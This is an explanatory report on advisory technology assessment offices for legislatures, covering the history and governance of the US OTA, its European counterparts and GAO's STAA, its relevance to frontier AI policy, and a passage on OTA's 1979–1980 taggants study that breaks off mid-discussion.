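# Advisory technology assessment for legislatures and its use for frontier AI

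## What technology assessment is and why legislatures set up offices for it

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's probable good and bad effects, and of the options for dealing with them, to inform a public decision. Universities, companies and government departments all practise it in some form, but it is best known as the work of small offices attached to legislatures. These offices advise legislators and cannot approve, forbid or regulate anything themselves. The model for most of them was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts OTA's output over that period at about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Several European parliaments took up the idea in the 1980s. Legislators now making decisions about artificial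 intelligence face some of the same difficulties that led Congress to create OTA.

### The definition in the 1972 Act

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* describes the job of technology assessment without defining the term outright. Under the Act, the basic function of the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of the uses of technology. "Early" means that the work comes before a decision, while lawmakers can still change course, and "probable" means that the results are estimates. An assessment must cover benefits as well as harms. Congress wanted to know about physical, biological, economic, social and political effects.

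Congress also set out the steps of an assessment. OTA's staff were to identify a technology's impacts and, where possible, trace cause and effect. They were then to look for other technical means and other programmes that would achieve the same goal, and compare the impacts of each. Where the evidence was too thin, they had to point out what research was missing. Lawmakers would treat the findings as one factor in their decisions, particularly when the federal government might support, manage or regulate a technology. A committee deciding whether to pay for a new aircraft needs an assessment as much as one deciding whether to restrict a pesticide.

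Much of the difficulty in assessing a technology lies in its indirect effects. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a briefing for members of Congress written two months after the Act became law, Hahn and Chalk (1972) defined technology assessment as a balanced analysis of all the significant consequences of an innovation, including secondary and delayed ones. They say a House subcommittee first used the term in an October 1966 report, when its worries included technological unemployment, toxic pesticides, radioactive waste and computer data banks that invaded personal liberty.

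Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired that subcommittee and later became OTA's first director, wanted assessors to stop fairly early in such a chain of effects. In a 1967 statement that the Congressional Research Service reprints, he proposed to concentrate on short-term effects that natural science could measure, and to treat people's present values and political motives as fixed. Congress wrote no such limit into the Act. The experts also disagreed about what they were being asked for. The National Academy of Sciences reported to the House in 1969 that some people used the term to mean environmental protection, others the measurement of social change, and others tighter control of the budget. OTA therefore started with a mandate that no settled method fully covered. Edward David, the White House science adviser, called the assessment process "very primitive" in Business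 Week's *The Debate Over Assessing Technology* (1972). Hahn and Chalk thought the methods were good enough to begin with, but warned Congress not to expect too much too soon.

### Regulation, auditing, model testing and health technology assessment

Technology assessment is meant to inform legislators, not to make and enforce binding rules as a regulator does. Nothing in the 1972 Act made any project wait for an OTA report, and Daddario insisted that his subcommittee did not intend rule-making. Hahn and Chalk added that an assessment does not determine whether anyone should use a technology. Many industrialists of the time still expected assessment to amount to regulation, and some called it "technology arrestment". Arthur Bueche, General Electric's head of research, told Business Week that he would not mind an office that informed members of Congress, but that a "police activity" would stifle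 innovation. They had some reason to worry, because a study of the Alaska pipeline's environmental impact had just delayed construction by two years. But assessment may even favour faster development. *The Genie in the Bottle*, in the magazine Resources, described it as a throttle as well as a brake, since a useful technology can stall when no single producer expects to profit from it for long.

Accounts differed on whether OTA would make recommendations. Marvin Esch, a Michigan Republican who backed the bill, assured the House that OTA would not recommend a course of action. But the Act allowed the members of Congress who governed OTA to report a recommendation if a majority of them agreed, and Hahn and Chalk expected OTA to send its summaries to committees "with or without recommendation". Even with recommendations, OTA's work would differ from regulation because nobody would have to follow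 them.

An auditor checks what an organisation has already done against a law, a budget or a standard. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican and one of the bill's main sponsors, gave this as a reason why Congress should not simply hand technology assessment to its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO made its examinations, he said, "after the water is over the dam". One organisation can do both auditing and technology assessment, though. GAO began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), in 2019.

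Testing a single AI model is narrower than technology assessment. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and measures, for example, how well it finds security flaws in software. The result holds for that model under those conditions. An assessment examines what happens when many people and firms use such models, who gains and who loses, and what a legislature could do about it. Test results are evidence for an assessment but cannot replace it. Congress made a similar distinction in 1972 when it barred the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. OTA could hire outside organisations and obtain data from federal agencies, so its staff depended on other people's measurements.

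Health technology assessment shares a name and some methods with the work done for legislatures, but it serves health systems, which use it to decide which drugs and devices to pay for and at what price. ISPOR's *What Is Health Technology Assessment?* defines it as a process that uses explicit methods to determine the value of a health technology, a definition that a group of international bodies in the field agreed on in 2020. INAHTA, a network of agencies that do this work, has 54 members in 33 countries. A legislature's office may also study medicines, but to answer a different question. OTA's first report dealt with generic drugs because manufacturers and government experts had given a Senate subcommittee contradictory testimony about whether companies could produce them.

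### The founding debate in Congress, 1963–1972

The demand for OTA grew out of complaints in Congress that it depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. In the early 1960s federal spending on science was rising fast, and most of the experts who could judge it advised the president. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) follows the complaint through a decade of hearings. George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, said in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. He admitted that they were not scientists, but said they were not the executive's "rubber stamps" either. James Fulton, a Pennsylvania Republican, agreed, saying that the Bureau of the Budget, an executive agency, gave Congress information with no scientific judgement of which programmes deserved the money.

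That August, Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, told the Senate that congressional committees relied for expert advice on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. This conflict of interest is a problem even when witnesses are honest. A witness whose laboratory depends on the vote has little reason to dwell on the alternatives, and a committee without its own experts may not know what to ask. Bartlett proposed a congressional Office of Science and Technology, but his bill never reached the floor. Even the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported his view, telling Daddario's subcommittee that the executive's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it.

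In 1964 Daddario's staff recommended better use of the National Academy of Sciences and more technically trained people on committee staffs and in the Legislative Reference Service (now the Congressional Research Service), rather than a new office. The idea of technology assessment came later, as Daddario grew more concerned about pollution and other side effects. The dispute over the supersonic transport, a proposed airliner, gave him a good example of how Congress lacked its own adviser to check competing claims. Opponents charged that the plane's engine emissions could cause skin cancer by disturbing the atmosphere, while supporters in the administration promised that overseas sales would help the balance of payments. Daddario told Business Week that both arguments lost credibility because of who was making them.

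At a 1970 hearing, Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, opposed the whole idea of technology assessment. He argued that societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects even in the past, let alone the future, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. His objection has force against assessors who claim to foresee everything, but it is weaker against assessment itself, because somebody has to find out that an emission is harmful, and roughly how harmful, before Congress can set a fee for it. The National Academy of Engineering had meanwhile tested the method. Its committee initially suspected that assessments would mainly obstruct new technology, but after three trial studies it concluded that groups of experts could give legislators a better basis for judgement. The trials showed that such studies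 were feasible, but not that their forecasts would be accurate.

When the bill reached the House floor in February 1972, its sponsors stressed the need for advice independent of the executive branch. Mosher told colleagues that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The original bill let the president appoint several members of OTA's governing board, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would control seven of the eleven votes. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats were heavily in favour, while Republicans split 76 to 79. Kunkle concludes that the bill would have failed without the promise of advice that the president did not control. The amendment supports his conclusion, although the vote does not show which members wanted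 independence and which wanted early warning about technology.

Opponents thought existing agencies could do the work for less money. Larry Winn, a Kansas Republican who approved of the bill's purpose, had said in 1970 that he hoped to get the job done and save the five million dollars. H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, asked why GAO could not hire the few people needed, and spoke of "one more boondoggling board". Lester Jayson, the director of the Legislative Reference Service, testified that his staff already studied the social effects of particular technologies and that two agencies would need more overhead than one.

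The sponsors replied that the existing agencies did different work. GAO's work was retrospective, and the Library of Congress, which housed Jayson's service, lacked the right skills and habits. John Davis, the Georgia Democrat who had taken over Daddario's subcommittee, added that extra staff for the science committee would not be enough because technology affected every committee. But the best argument for a separate office came from Jayson himself. He conceded that any serious assessment would be controversial and that his service had no experience defending its findings against interests that wanted to change or suppress them. A new office would at least keep such fights away from a service every member relied on. The House accepted the case for a new office, but critics of OTA raised the sponsors' opponents' objection again in 1995.

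### The spread to Europe

European parliaments had a similar complaint about their own governments. During debates on nuclear power, space and cable networks in the early 1980s, the French Parliament concluded that it could not assess the government's decisions on technology, and in July 1983 it voted unanimously to create its own office, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). Offices followed in Denmark and the Netherlands in 1986, at the European Parliament in 1987, in the United Kingdom in 1989 and in Germany in 1990, according to Delvenne. Public deliberation mattered much more to many of the European founders than it did at OTA, where expert analysis for lawmakers dominated, according to Hennen and Nierling in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*. In 1990 the British, French, German,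 Dutch and Danish offices and that of the European Parliament founded EPTA. Peissl and Barland, in *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, credit the initiative to Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board. EPTA now has 14 full members, and its associates include the United States, Japan and Korea.

### Frontier AI and the decisions legislatures face

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that their developers have not yet released. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, so its effects concern nearly every legislative committee, as Davis said of technology in general. A frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. Because the category includes unreleased models, some of the evidence about it exists only inside the companies. Bartlett's complaint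 about government scientists applies closely to AI developers, who know the most about the models and also have the most at stake in the decision. Some of the existing offices have begun work on AI. For example, EPTA lists a current German project on the potential and risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Legislatures face several kinds of decision about frontier AI. They can require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model, as many countries do for medicines, but must then decide what evidence developers have to provide and who judges it. They can limit the pace of development, which delays benefits as well as harms and may achieve little if developers in other countries carry on. They have to decide whether the company that built a model, the business that used it or the person who gave it instructions is liable when it causes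 damage. They also influence where companies build the data centres that train and run models. Tests of a model's abilities would help most with decisions about approval, but would be of little use to a committee weighing a data centre's demand for electricity and water against the jobs and tax revenue it might bring.

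## Who governs the offices and who may ask them questions

Legislatures differ in who may ask for advice on subjects such as a licensing scheme for AI models or a data centre's water supply. In some, that right belongs mainly to committee chairs, in others to any large enough group of members, and a few offices choose most of their own subjects. Legislators who control an office closely are more likely to read its reports, but they can also stop it from studying subjects that embarrass them. OTA's rules are the easiest to examine, because Congress wrote nearly all of them into the 1972 Act.

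### OTA's board, director and advisory council

OTA's board had twelve voting members, six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. A party-line vote would therefore have ended in a tie, whereas on most congressional committees the majority party has enough seats to win one. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appointed the voting members, and OTA's director sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the chambers every two years, and the vice-chair came from the other chamber.

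The board set OTA's policies and the director carried them out. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner, but neither party could have dismissed him alone because they had equal numbers on the board. Congress barred the director and his deputy from any other employment, and they needed the board's approval to hold a position in an organisation that had a contract with OTA.

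Davis, Mosher and Esch, who had spoken for the bill in the House, all sat on the first board in 1973. Winn, who had hoped to save the money, joined later. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), 31 members of Congress served on the board, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Ernest Hollings stayed from the first meeting to the last. OTA's staff dedicated that report, their last, to the board and wrote that it was no "figurehead or rubber stamp group". The staff had reason to be grateful, since the board's members had just fought to save the office, but Kennedy's and Hollings's long service suggests that senior legislators thought the board worth their time.

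OTA was accused of bias even though both parties had equal numbers on its board. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro complained that its studies concentrated on Kennedy's concerns and agreed with his views. Other critics, cited by the Congressional Research Service, thought that OTA answered mainly to its board, a very narrow constituency. Only twelve of the 535 members of Congress sat on the board, and the rest had no part in running the office.

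Congress also gave OTA an advisory council of twelve. The board appointed ten members from the public for up to two four-year terms each, choosing people eminent in science or engineering or experienced in running technological programmes. The other two were the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, the agencies that opponents of the bill had wanted to use instead of OTA. Their seats should have helped to prevent duplication by letting them see OTA's plans, but the council reviewed plans and findings only when the board asked it to. Daddario told a hearing in 1977 that the bill's drafters had invented the council in a hurry, to bring in the public, and had left its role "ill-defined".

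Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the Act. The U.S. Code's *Technology Assessment Advisory Council* section still lists the council's twelve seats. To revive the office under its old rules, Congress would have to appropriate money and fill the board and the council again.

### Requests, subpoenas and information from agencies

The board or the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. A committee chair could act on his own initiative, or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Minority members therefore had a recognised way to ask for a study, but the request still went through the chair. An ordinary member of Congress had no right to start one.

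The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls in 1984 but objected to work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Its main example was a paper that it thought politically motivated and that was critical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Three outside analysts commended the paper after OTA's director asked them to review it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. The dispute shows why the board's part in starting a study mattered, since a subject was harder to call partisan when members of both parties had already agreed to study it.

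OTA could ask any executive department or agency for data, estimates and technical help, and the U.S. Congress required them to supply it. Agencies could also lend OTA their staff. Private companies had no such duty. OTA could compel a company to hand over documents or send a witness only if a majority of its board voted for a subpoena. An analyst who needed a manufacturer's unpublished test results therefore depended on the company's goodwill or on the politicians on the board voting for a subpoena. OTA had no laboratories in which to repeat the tests, but it could hire contractors, set up task forces and accept help from unpaid volunteers.

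The board also had a say over publication. OTA had to make its findings available to the committee that had asked for them. It could also publish them, except for material protected by security laws and anything the board chose to withhold under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

### OTA's budget and staff

OTA's first appropriation, for the 1974 fiscal year, was $2 million. Its last full appropriation, for 1995, was $21.3 million, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Adjusted for inflation, its funding was highest in 1992.

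Published figures for OTA's staff range from 143 to more than 200 for nearly the same years. OTA's yearly spending law capped its "staff employees" at 130 from 1978, 139 in 1984 and 143 from 1985 until it closed. OTA reported exactly 143 people from 1985 to 1991, but federal budget documents showed 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993. The Congressional Research Service could find no consistent measure for the whole period. The later figures are for paid working years, which need not match the number of employees, and the Service suggests that OTA may also have begun to count contractors. If that is right, OTA did not break the cap or grow by a third in a year. Representative Amo Houghton, who chaired the board in 1995, thanked "more than 200" people at OTA when it closed, while another member put its jobs at 190 in the debate over its budget.

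All these counts leave out most of the people who contributed to the reports. Every year several hundred outside experts and interested parties, and in some years as many as 1,500, sat on OTA's panels or attended its workshops. A successor with 143 employees but no money for contractors and panels would be a much smaller office than OTA was.

### A committee of members: France's OPECST

European parliaments borrowed OTA's purpose more than its structure. EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish permanent parliamentary committees, separate units within a parliament's administration, and independent institutions with a mandate to advise parliament. Germany's arrangement, a research institute working under contract, fits none of these categories neatly.

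In France, members of parliament carry out the assessments themselves. OPECST, the office the French Parliament created in 1983, consists of eighteen deputies from the National Assembly and eighteen senators, with seats divided among the political groups in proportion to their size. The chair alternates between the two chambers every three years. EPTA's *France* lists a senator, Stéphane Piednoir, as chair and a deputy, Pierre Henriet, as first vice-chair.

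Only parliamentarians can refer a subject to OPECST. The referral can come from a standing or special committee or from the bureau of either chamber (the members who manage its business). The bureau can act on its own initiative or at the request of sixty deputies, forty senators or the leader of a political group. Sixty deputies are about a tenth of the Assembly, so a mid-sized opposition party can propose a study without going through a committee chair. Since 1991 Parliament has also required some studies by law.

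OPECST then appoints one or two of its own members as rapporteurs, who investigate the subject and write the report. OPECST says it tries to pair a deputy with a senator, the left with the right, and a woman with a man. A parliamentary civil servant assists the rapporteurs, and they can hire outside experts. A scientific council of 24 advises the office as a whole. Unlike OTA analysts, the rapporteurs personally have the authority to investigate any state agency and see its documents, except those on military matters or state security. If they run into difficulties, OPECST can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry.

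All of OPECST's members decide whether to publish the report, and the office describes these decisions as mostly unanimous. Agreement between left and right makes a report hard to dismiss, though members may reach it by leaving out whatever they could not agree on.

The main advantage of a committee is that legislators write the report themselves, so nobody has to persuade them to read it. They can put recommendations in it, as OPECST's rapporteurs do, and then argue for them in the chamber. The disadvantage is that they have party loyalties and limited time. Proportional membership also gives the largest groups the most seats, whereas OTA's board gave the two parties equal numbers. When the government's supporters hold a majority, a French report on a programme the government favours therefore needs the consent of some of them.

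### Units inside parliament: POST and STOA

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started in 1989 on charitable donations, and Parliament took over its funding a few years later. A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and parliamentary officials oversees POST and guides its choice of subjects. Scientific advisers employed by Parliament and doctoral students on placements write the briefings in-house and send them to outside experts for comment. The briefings set out evidence and policy issues without recommending what Parliament should do.

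POST's staff work in Parliament alongside the members and clerks they advise, so they can learn early what a committee is about to take up. They do not report to a minister, and members do not have to put their names to a briefing. But they serve both Houses and every party, so they have good reason to avoid appearing to take sides. They also depend on the parliamentary administration for money and staff positions.

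STOA, the European Parliament's office, gives members of the Parliament a larger role. They make up its panel, and most of them represent committees with an interest in technology. Any member or committee can propose a project, and the panel decides which to support. A secretariat in the Parliament's research service manages the projects, and outside contractors do much of the work. Contracting lets a small secretariat cover subjects in which it has no specialist, but the expertise leaves with the contractor when the project ends, so a member with a follow-up question a year later may find nobody on staff who did the original analysis.

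### A research institute under contract: German TAB

Since 1990, the German Bundestag has contracted a research institute in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), to run its technology assessment office, TAB, in Berlin. TAB's analysts therefore work for parliament but are employed by a scientific institution.

The Bundestag's committee for research and technology assessment directs the work of TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. Other committees and the parliamentary groups propose subjects. A small panel with a member from each group prepares the choice of subjects and follows the studies, usually deciding by consensus. When TAB finishes a report, the committee decides whether to accept it, and the Bundestag then publishes it as a parliamentary paper. Consensus on the subject gives every party some stake in the result, but it can also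 let one group hold up a study that the others want.

The committee chooses the questions under the contract, and the institute is responsible for the answers. KIT has a scientific reputation to protect beyond its work for the Bundestag, and its researchers can return to other work if the Bundestag dislikes their findings. The contract runs for a fixed term, usually five years, so the arrangement is never entirely secure. Members can replace the contractor without abolishing the office, an option Congress did not have with OTA.

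### Independent institutes: the Rathenau Institute and the Danish Board of Technology

The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands has looser ties to its parliament. It informs both parliament and the public, and its board sets its work programme. The ministry of education, culture and science provides most of its money, the minister appoints the board, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences houses it administratively. Members of parliament can suggest subjects, but the institute can also examine a technology that no committee has asked about and keep working on it through a change of government. It has to work harder for legislators' attention because no member has commissioned its reports or voted to release them.

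The Danish Board of Technology was a similar institution. It too advised parliament and had its own governing board, and it became known for its consensus conferences, in which panels of lay citizens question experts and write a joint judgement on a technology. The board chose its own projects and received state funding through a ministry. After the government withdrew that funding, the organisation continued from 2012 as a private foundation supported by project grants. EPTA now lists the foundation as an associate, without a vote in the network's council.

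Both institutes chose what to study independently of parliament but relied on a minister's budget. A government that disliked their work could act against them more easily than against an office funded by parliament. The best safeguard would probably be a legislature that valued the reports enough to defend them, but it is hard for an institute to earn that support when it works at a distance from parliament.

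### STAA: a team inside the congressional auditor

STAA, the American office whose work is now most like OTA's, grew out of a pilot project. In 2001 House and Senate negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment but didn't name a subject. Three senators asked for one on border control, and GAO settled on biometrics, the use of features such as fingerprints to identify people. A 2004 Senate bill would have given GAO a formal assessment programme with an advisory panel and $2 million a year, but it never left committee. In 2018 negotiators encouraged GAO to create a more prominent office for science and technology, and GAO set up STAA in January 2019, mostly from existing groups.

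Congress gave nearly all these instructions in reports that accompanied spending bills, which do not have the standing of a statute. The Congressional Research Service concludes that GAO has no statutory authority specifically for technology assessment. A 2008 spending act let GAO use up to $2.5 million for such studies, although GAO (2019) describes this as permanent authorisation of its assessment programme. No law defines STAA's duties or protects its existence. GAO created the team through an internal reorganisation and could presumably break it up the same way. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from July, would make STAA a permanent office by statute.

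STAA uses GAO's general powers instead. GAO can start work only if either chamber orders it, a committee with responsibility for the subject requests it, or GAO's own head, the Comptroller General, decides to do it. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027*, told a House subcommittee that requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources. But STAA often starts technology assessments on its own initiative so that one report can serve several committees, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). For example, four committees and eight other members had expressed interest in its 2023 assessment of fusion energy. Individual members can also ask for a quick consultation, sometimes within 24 hours, and GAO gave more than 90 of these in 2024.

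The Comptroller General has unusually strong job security. A commission of ten members of Congress from both parties and both chambers recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate must agree. The term is fifteen years without renewal, and only Congress can remove the holder. A Comptroller General can therefore publish an unwelcome assessment with much less to fear than OTA's director had. But the president chooses the nominee, and in 1972 the House rejected even a partial role for the president in appointing OTA's board. The post had no permanent holder in March 2026, when Orice Williams Brown presented GAO's budget as acting Comptroller General.

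STAA began with 49 staff. It had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022), and GAO projected 175 for 2025. The projection is above OTA's old cap, but many of these staff do other work, such as auditing federal science programmes, checking the cost estimates and schedules of large projects, and developing data tools for auditors. The projection may also be out of date. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees have left GAO since the budget disputes of 2025, but does not give the number from STAA. GAO's 2027 budget request has no separate line for the team. GAO's last published estimate for the team was about $15 million for salaries and benefits in 2020, when it was aiming for 70 staff.

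### The offices compared

The last column gives exact staff numbers only for the two American offices, and it gives the number of members for OPECST. The American figures are hard to compare because OTA did little besides assessment, while STAA also does a good deal of other work.

| Office | Who chooses topics | Who approves release | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
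| OTA (1972–1995) | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | OTA, subject to the board's power to withhold | The board, for up to six years | Congress, in a separate appropriation | Cap of 143 employees, 190–210 on wider counts; $21.3 million in 1995 |
| OPECST (France) | Committees and the bureaus of both chambers, including at the request of 60 deputies or 40 senators | Its 36 members | The chair alternates between the chambers every three years | Parliament | 36 members of parliament, with civil servants and hired experts |
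| POST (UK) | Its board of MPs, peers and outside experts, with the staff | POST, after outside review | The parliamentary administration | Both Houses | A small staff of advisers, plus doctoral students |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Its panel, from members' and committees' proposals | The panel | The panel elects its chair; the administration staffs the secretariat | The European Parliament | A small secretariat, plus contractors |
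| German TAB | The research committee, from proposals by committees and groups | The research committee | KIT, as contractor | The Bundestag, under contract | A small research team |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | Its own board | The institute | The minister appoints the board that oversees the director | Mainly the education ministry | Several dozen staff |
| Danish Board of Technology (until 2012) | Its own board | The organisation itself | Its own board | The state, through a ministry | A small secretariat |
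| STAA (US) | Committees, either chamber, or the Comptroller General | GAO | The Comptroller General | Congress, within GAO's budget | 175 staff projected for 2025; no separate budget |

An office can move closer to legislators without losing its independence. German TAB takes its questions from a parliamentary committee, but its analysts work for a research institute that the committee does not run. STAA has more freedom than OTA had to choose subjects, and it also answers individual members whom OTA had no duty to serve. If legislators choose the subjects, an office is likely to work on something they need. Their control over publication is more dangerous to independence, because by then they have seen the findings and know whom the findings will hurt. OPECST and German TAB leave both decisions to members of parliament and rely on agreement between the parties to prevent abuse.

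An office's funding source affects how easily opponents can punish it for a report. OTA had its own appropriation, so Congress could end it by deleting one item. STAA has no such item, so opponents would have to persuade GAO to disband it or cut GAO as a whole. Congress may also cut GAO for reasons unrelated to STAA. A House subcommittee approved a bill in April 2026 that would cut GAO's funding by $200 million, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter from the government watchdog POGO. The House considered a deeper cut in 2025, but it did not become law. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned that the 2025 cut would undo the science and technology expertise Congress had told GAO to build, MeriTalk reported.

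## How a question becomes a report

OTA's main product was the full assessment, a book-length study that its staff wrote with extensive outside help. Whether members of both parties would trust the result depended largely on how the staff gathered evidence, whom they consulted and how they presented Congress's options.

### From request to release

A study usually began with a letter from a committee chair, often with the support of the committee's senior minority member. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, OTA's staff first checked whether they had the resources, whether OTA could supply what the committee wanted, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. A chair who only wanted a study to use against the other party would have had trouble getting it approved,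 because that party held half the votes on the board.

The director next needed a project team. OTA (1993) reviewed 18 of its own reports and found that the average team had four members, including the project director. Two-thirds of the teams had a natural scientist or engineer and two-thirds had a social or policy scientist, but only three had an economist. Most of the studies cost between $300,000 and $600,000. About 40 per cent of OTA's researchers held temporary appointments for particular assessments, so the office could hire a specialist in nuclear waste, for example, without having to keep that person on after the assessment ended.

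For each major study, OTA also set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. The panel suggested approaches early on and criticised drafts towards the end. OTA looked for people who disagreed with one another and did not try to bring them to a consensus. OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions, so a company or campaign group could join a panel without endorsing the report. The staff also heard the group's objections in time to act on them.

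Much of the evidence came from workshops and published research. About half the projects in the 1993 sample used each of these, roughly 30 per cent used reports by contractors, and only about 20 per cent did their own quantitative analysis. An OTA assessment was thus mainly a critical synthesis of what other people knew.

Outsiders and OTA staff reviewed drafts over several rounds. After the director approved the final text and the board authorised its release, OTA sent the report to the committee that had asked for it and a summary to every member of Congress. OTA then published the report.

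### Options instead of recommendations

OTA reports normally ended with policy options, each set out with its advantages and drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, who contrasted this with the National Academies, which generally bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. He argued that many members want a trustworthy account of the choices so that they can make up their own minds, and do not want to be told what to do.

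Options also keep expert judgements separate from political ones. *Critical Connections*, an OTA report on communications technology, gave Congress more than 50 options and warned that it could not fully pursue all of its goals. For example, a network could not maximize both security and public access. Engineers can estimate how much a security measure would reduce access, but they have no special authority to decide whether the added security is worth it.

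Many of OTA's staff believed that the 1972 Act prohibited recommendations. The five colleagues who carried out the self-study found no such ban in the Act, and no written policy on the matter from the board or a director. Seven of the 18 reports they read contained explicit or implicit recommendations, and they thought the evidence supported those in only three. Most of the congressional staff they consulted considered recommendations risky for OTA, and one pointed out that OTA, unlike Congress, was not accountable for what it said. But many also thought that OTA should tell Congress honestly when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one way of reaching a goal. Former project directors were also divided. One thought that OTA would have no reason to exist if it became another advocate, while a second wanted it to care less about balance and more about being "an agent of change".

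An office can still steer its readers by choosing which options to list. A former congressional aide complained that the options in one report were "not really options at all but recommendations hidden under another name". An outside expert criticised OTA for typically proposing more federal intervention, and only three of the 18 reports had an option that would reduce the federal role. The self-study described some of this as natural in advice to a federal legislature, but warned that readers could take it for ideological bias. Listing options therefore protects an office from charges of advocacy only if the list includes options that its own staff would not choose.

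### The taggants study, 1979–1980

In the spring of 1979 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs was considering a bill to make manufacturers put taggants, tiny markers, into commercial explosives and gunpowder. On 7 May its Democratic chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, and a Republican colleague, Jacob Javits, asked OTA for an independent review of the evidence by 6 August. They wanted to know how safe and effective taggants were, what they would cost, what would happen if the law exempted some explosives, and what the alternatives were. OTA's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) came out the following April, eight months late.

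The bill covered two devices. An identification taggant was a microscopic plastic chip, developed by 3M, with coloured layers that formed a code. Investigators could recover chips that survived an explosion from the debris, read the code and obtain a list of the last legal buyers of that batch of explosives. A detection taggant was a capsule that gave off a distinctive vapour, which an airport machine could sense through a suitcase. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had sponsored the work on both. In a pilot programme from 1977, four manufacturers added the 3M chips to 6.4 million pounds of explosives, according to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*.

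Makers of explosives and gunpowder thought the bill premature because the testing was unfinished. They argued that adding a foreign substance might make explosives unsafe, that the programme would be extremely expensive and that it would do little for the police. The bill's supporters replied that taggants were inert and need not cost much. They added that the police would find taggants extremely useful because bombings were so hard to prevent or solve by existing methods.

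OTA put both sides on its panel of twenty. A law school dean chaired it, and the members included executives from du Pont and other manufacturers, a director of the National Rifle Association, an FBI agent, a New York police officer and a representative of the airline pilots. The principal investigator worked for a contractor, Science Applications. With so little time, OTA did hardly any original research and relied mainly on existing studies and on interviews with manufacturers, mines, police forces and experts on terrorism. It sent a questionnaire to 980 members of a police chiefs' association. Only 114 replied in time, and an error in the covering explanation made taggants seem more precise than they were, so OTA used the answers cautiously. Because earlier field tests had given contradictory results, OTA ran a few of its own to see whether investigators could recover taggants from bombed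 cars.

The staff first examined whether taggants worked and were safe, then estimated costs and benefits assuming that both problems had been solved. This let them finish the study before the safety tests were complete, but their cost figures applied to a product that might still have to change.

OTA found no sign of a safety problem when manufacturers mixed the 3M chips with dynamite, black powder and several other explosives. But the chips reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and with one booster, an explosive used to set off others. The reactions occurred at high temperatures and unusually high taggant concentrations. OTA concluded that manufacturers could not safely add the chips to those two products until somebody resolved the problem. There was almost no evidence on the safety of detection taggants.

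OTA's cost estimates varied ninefold with the design of the programme:

| Programme | How often the code changes | Blasting agents tagged? | Detection machines | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Yearly for each product | No | 800 | $30 million |
| Baseline | Every shift for each product | No | 1,500 | $45 million |
| High-level | Every 10,000 pounds of explosive | Yes | 5,000 | $268 million |

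The difference between the last two rows also helped to explain why the two sides' estimates were so far apart. The manufacturers had read the bill as covering blasting agents, the cheap mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil that mines use in enormous quantities, whereas ATF had planned to leave them out, so part of the disagreement was about which programme they were pricing. OTA could clarify this without new science because it had access to both sides and no stake in either figure. Under the baseline programme, the price of the more sensitive high explosives would rise by about 12 per cent and that of gunpowder by just under 8 per cent.

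The benefits were harder to estimate, and OTA found it impossible to calculate how many bombings taggants would solve or deter. It judged that identification taggants would help to investigate almost all significant bombings with commercial explosives, and that detection taggants would protect airports and similar sites very well. But most bombings took place where nobody was likely to install a detector. Leaving gunpowder out of the programme would greatly reduce its value, because criminals could switch to pipe bombs.

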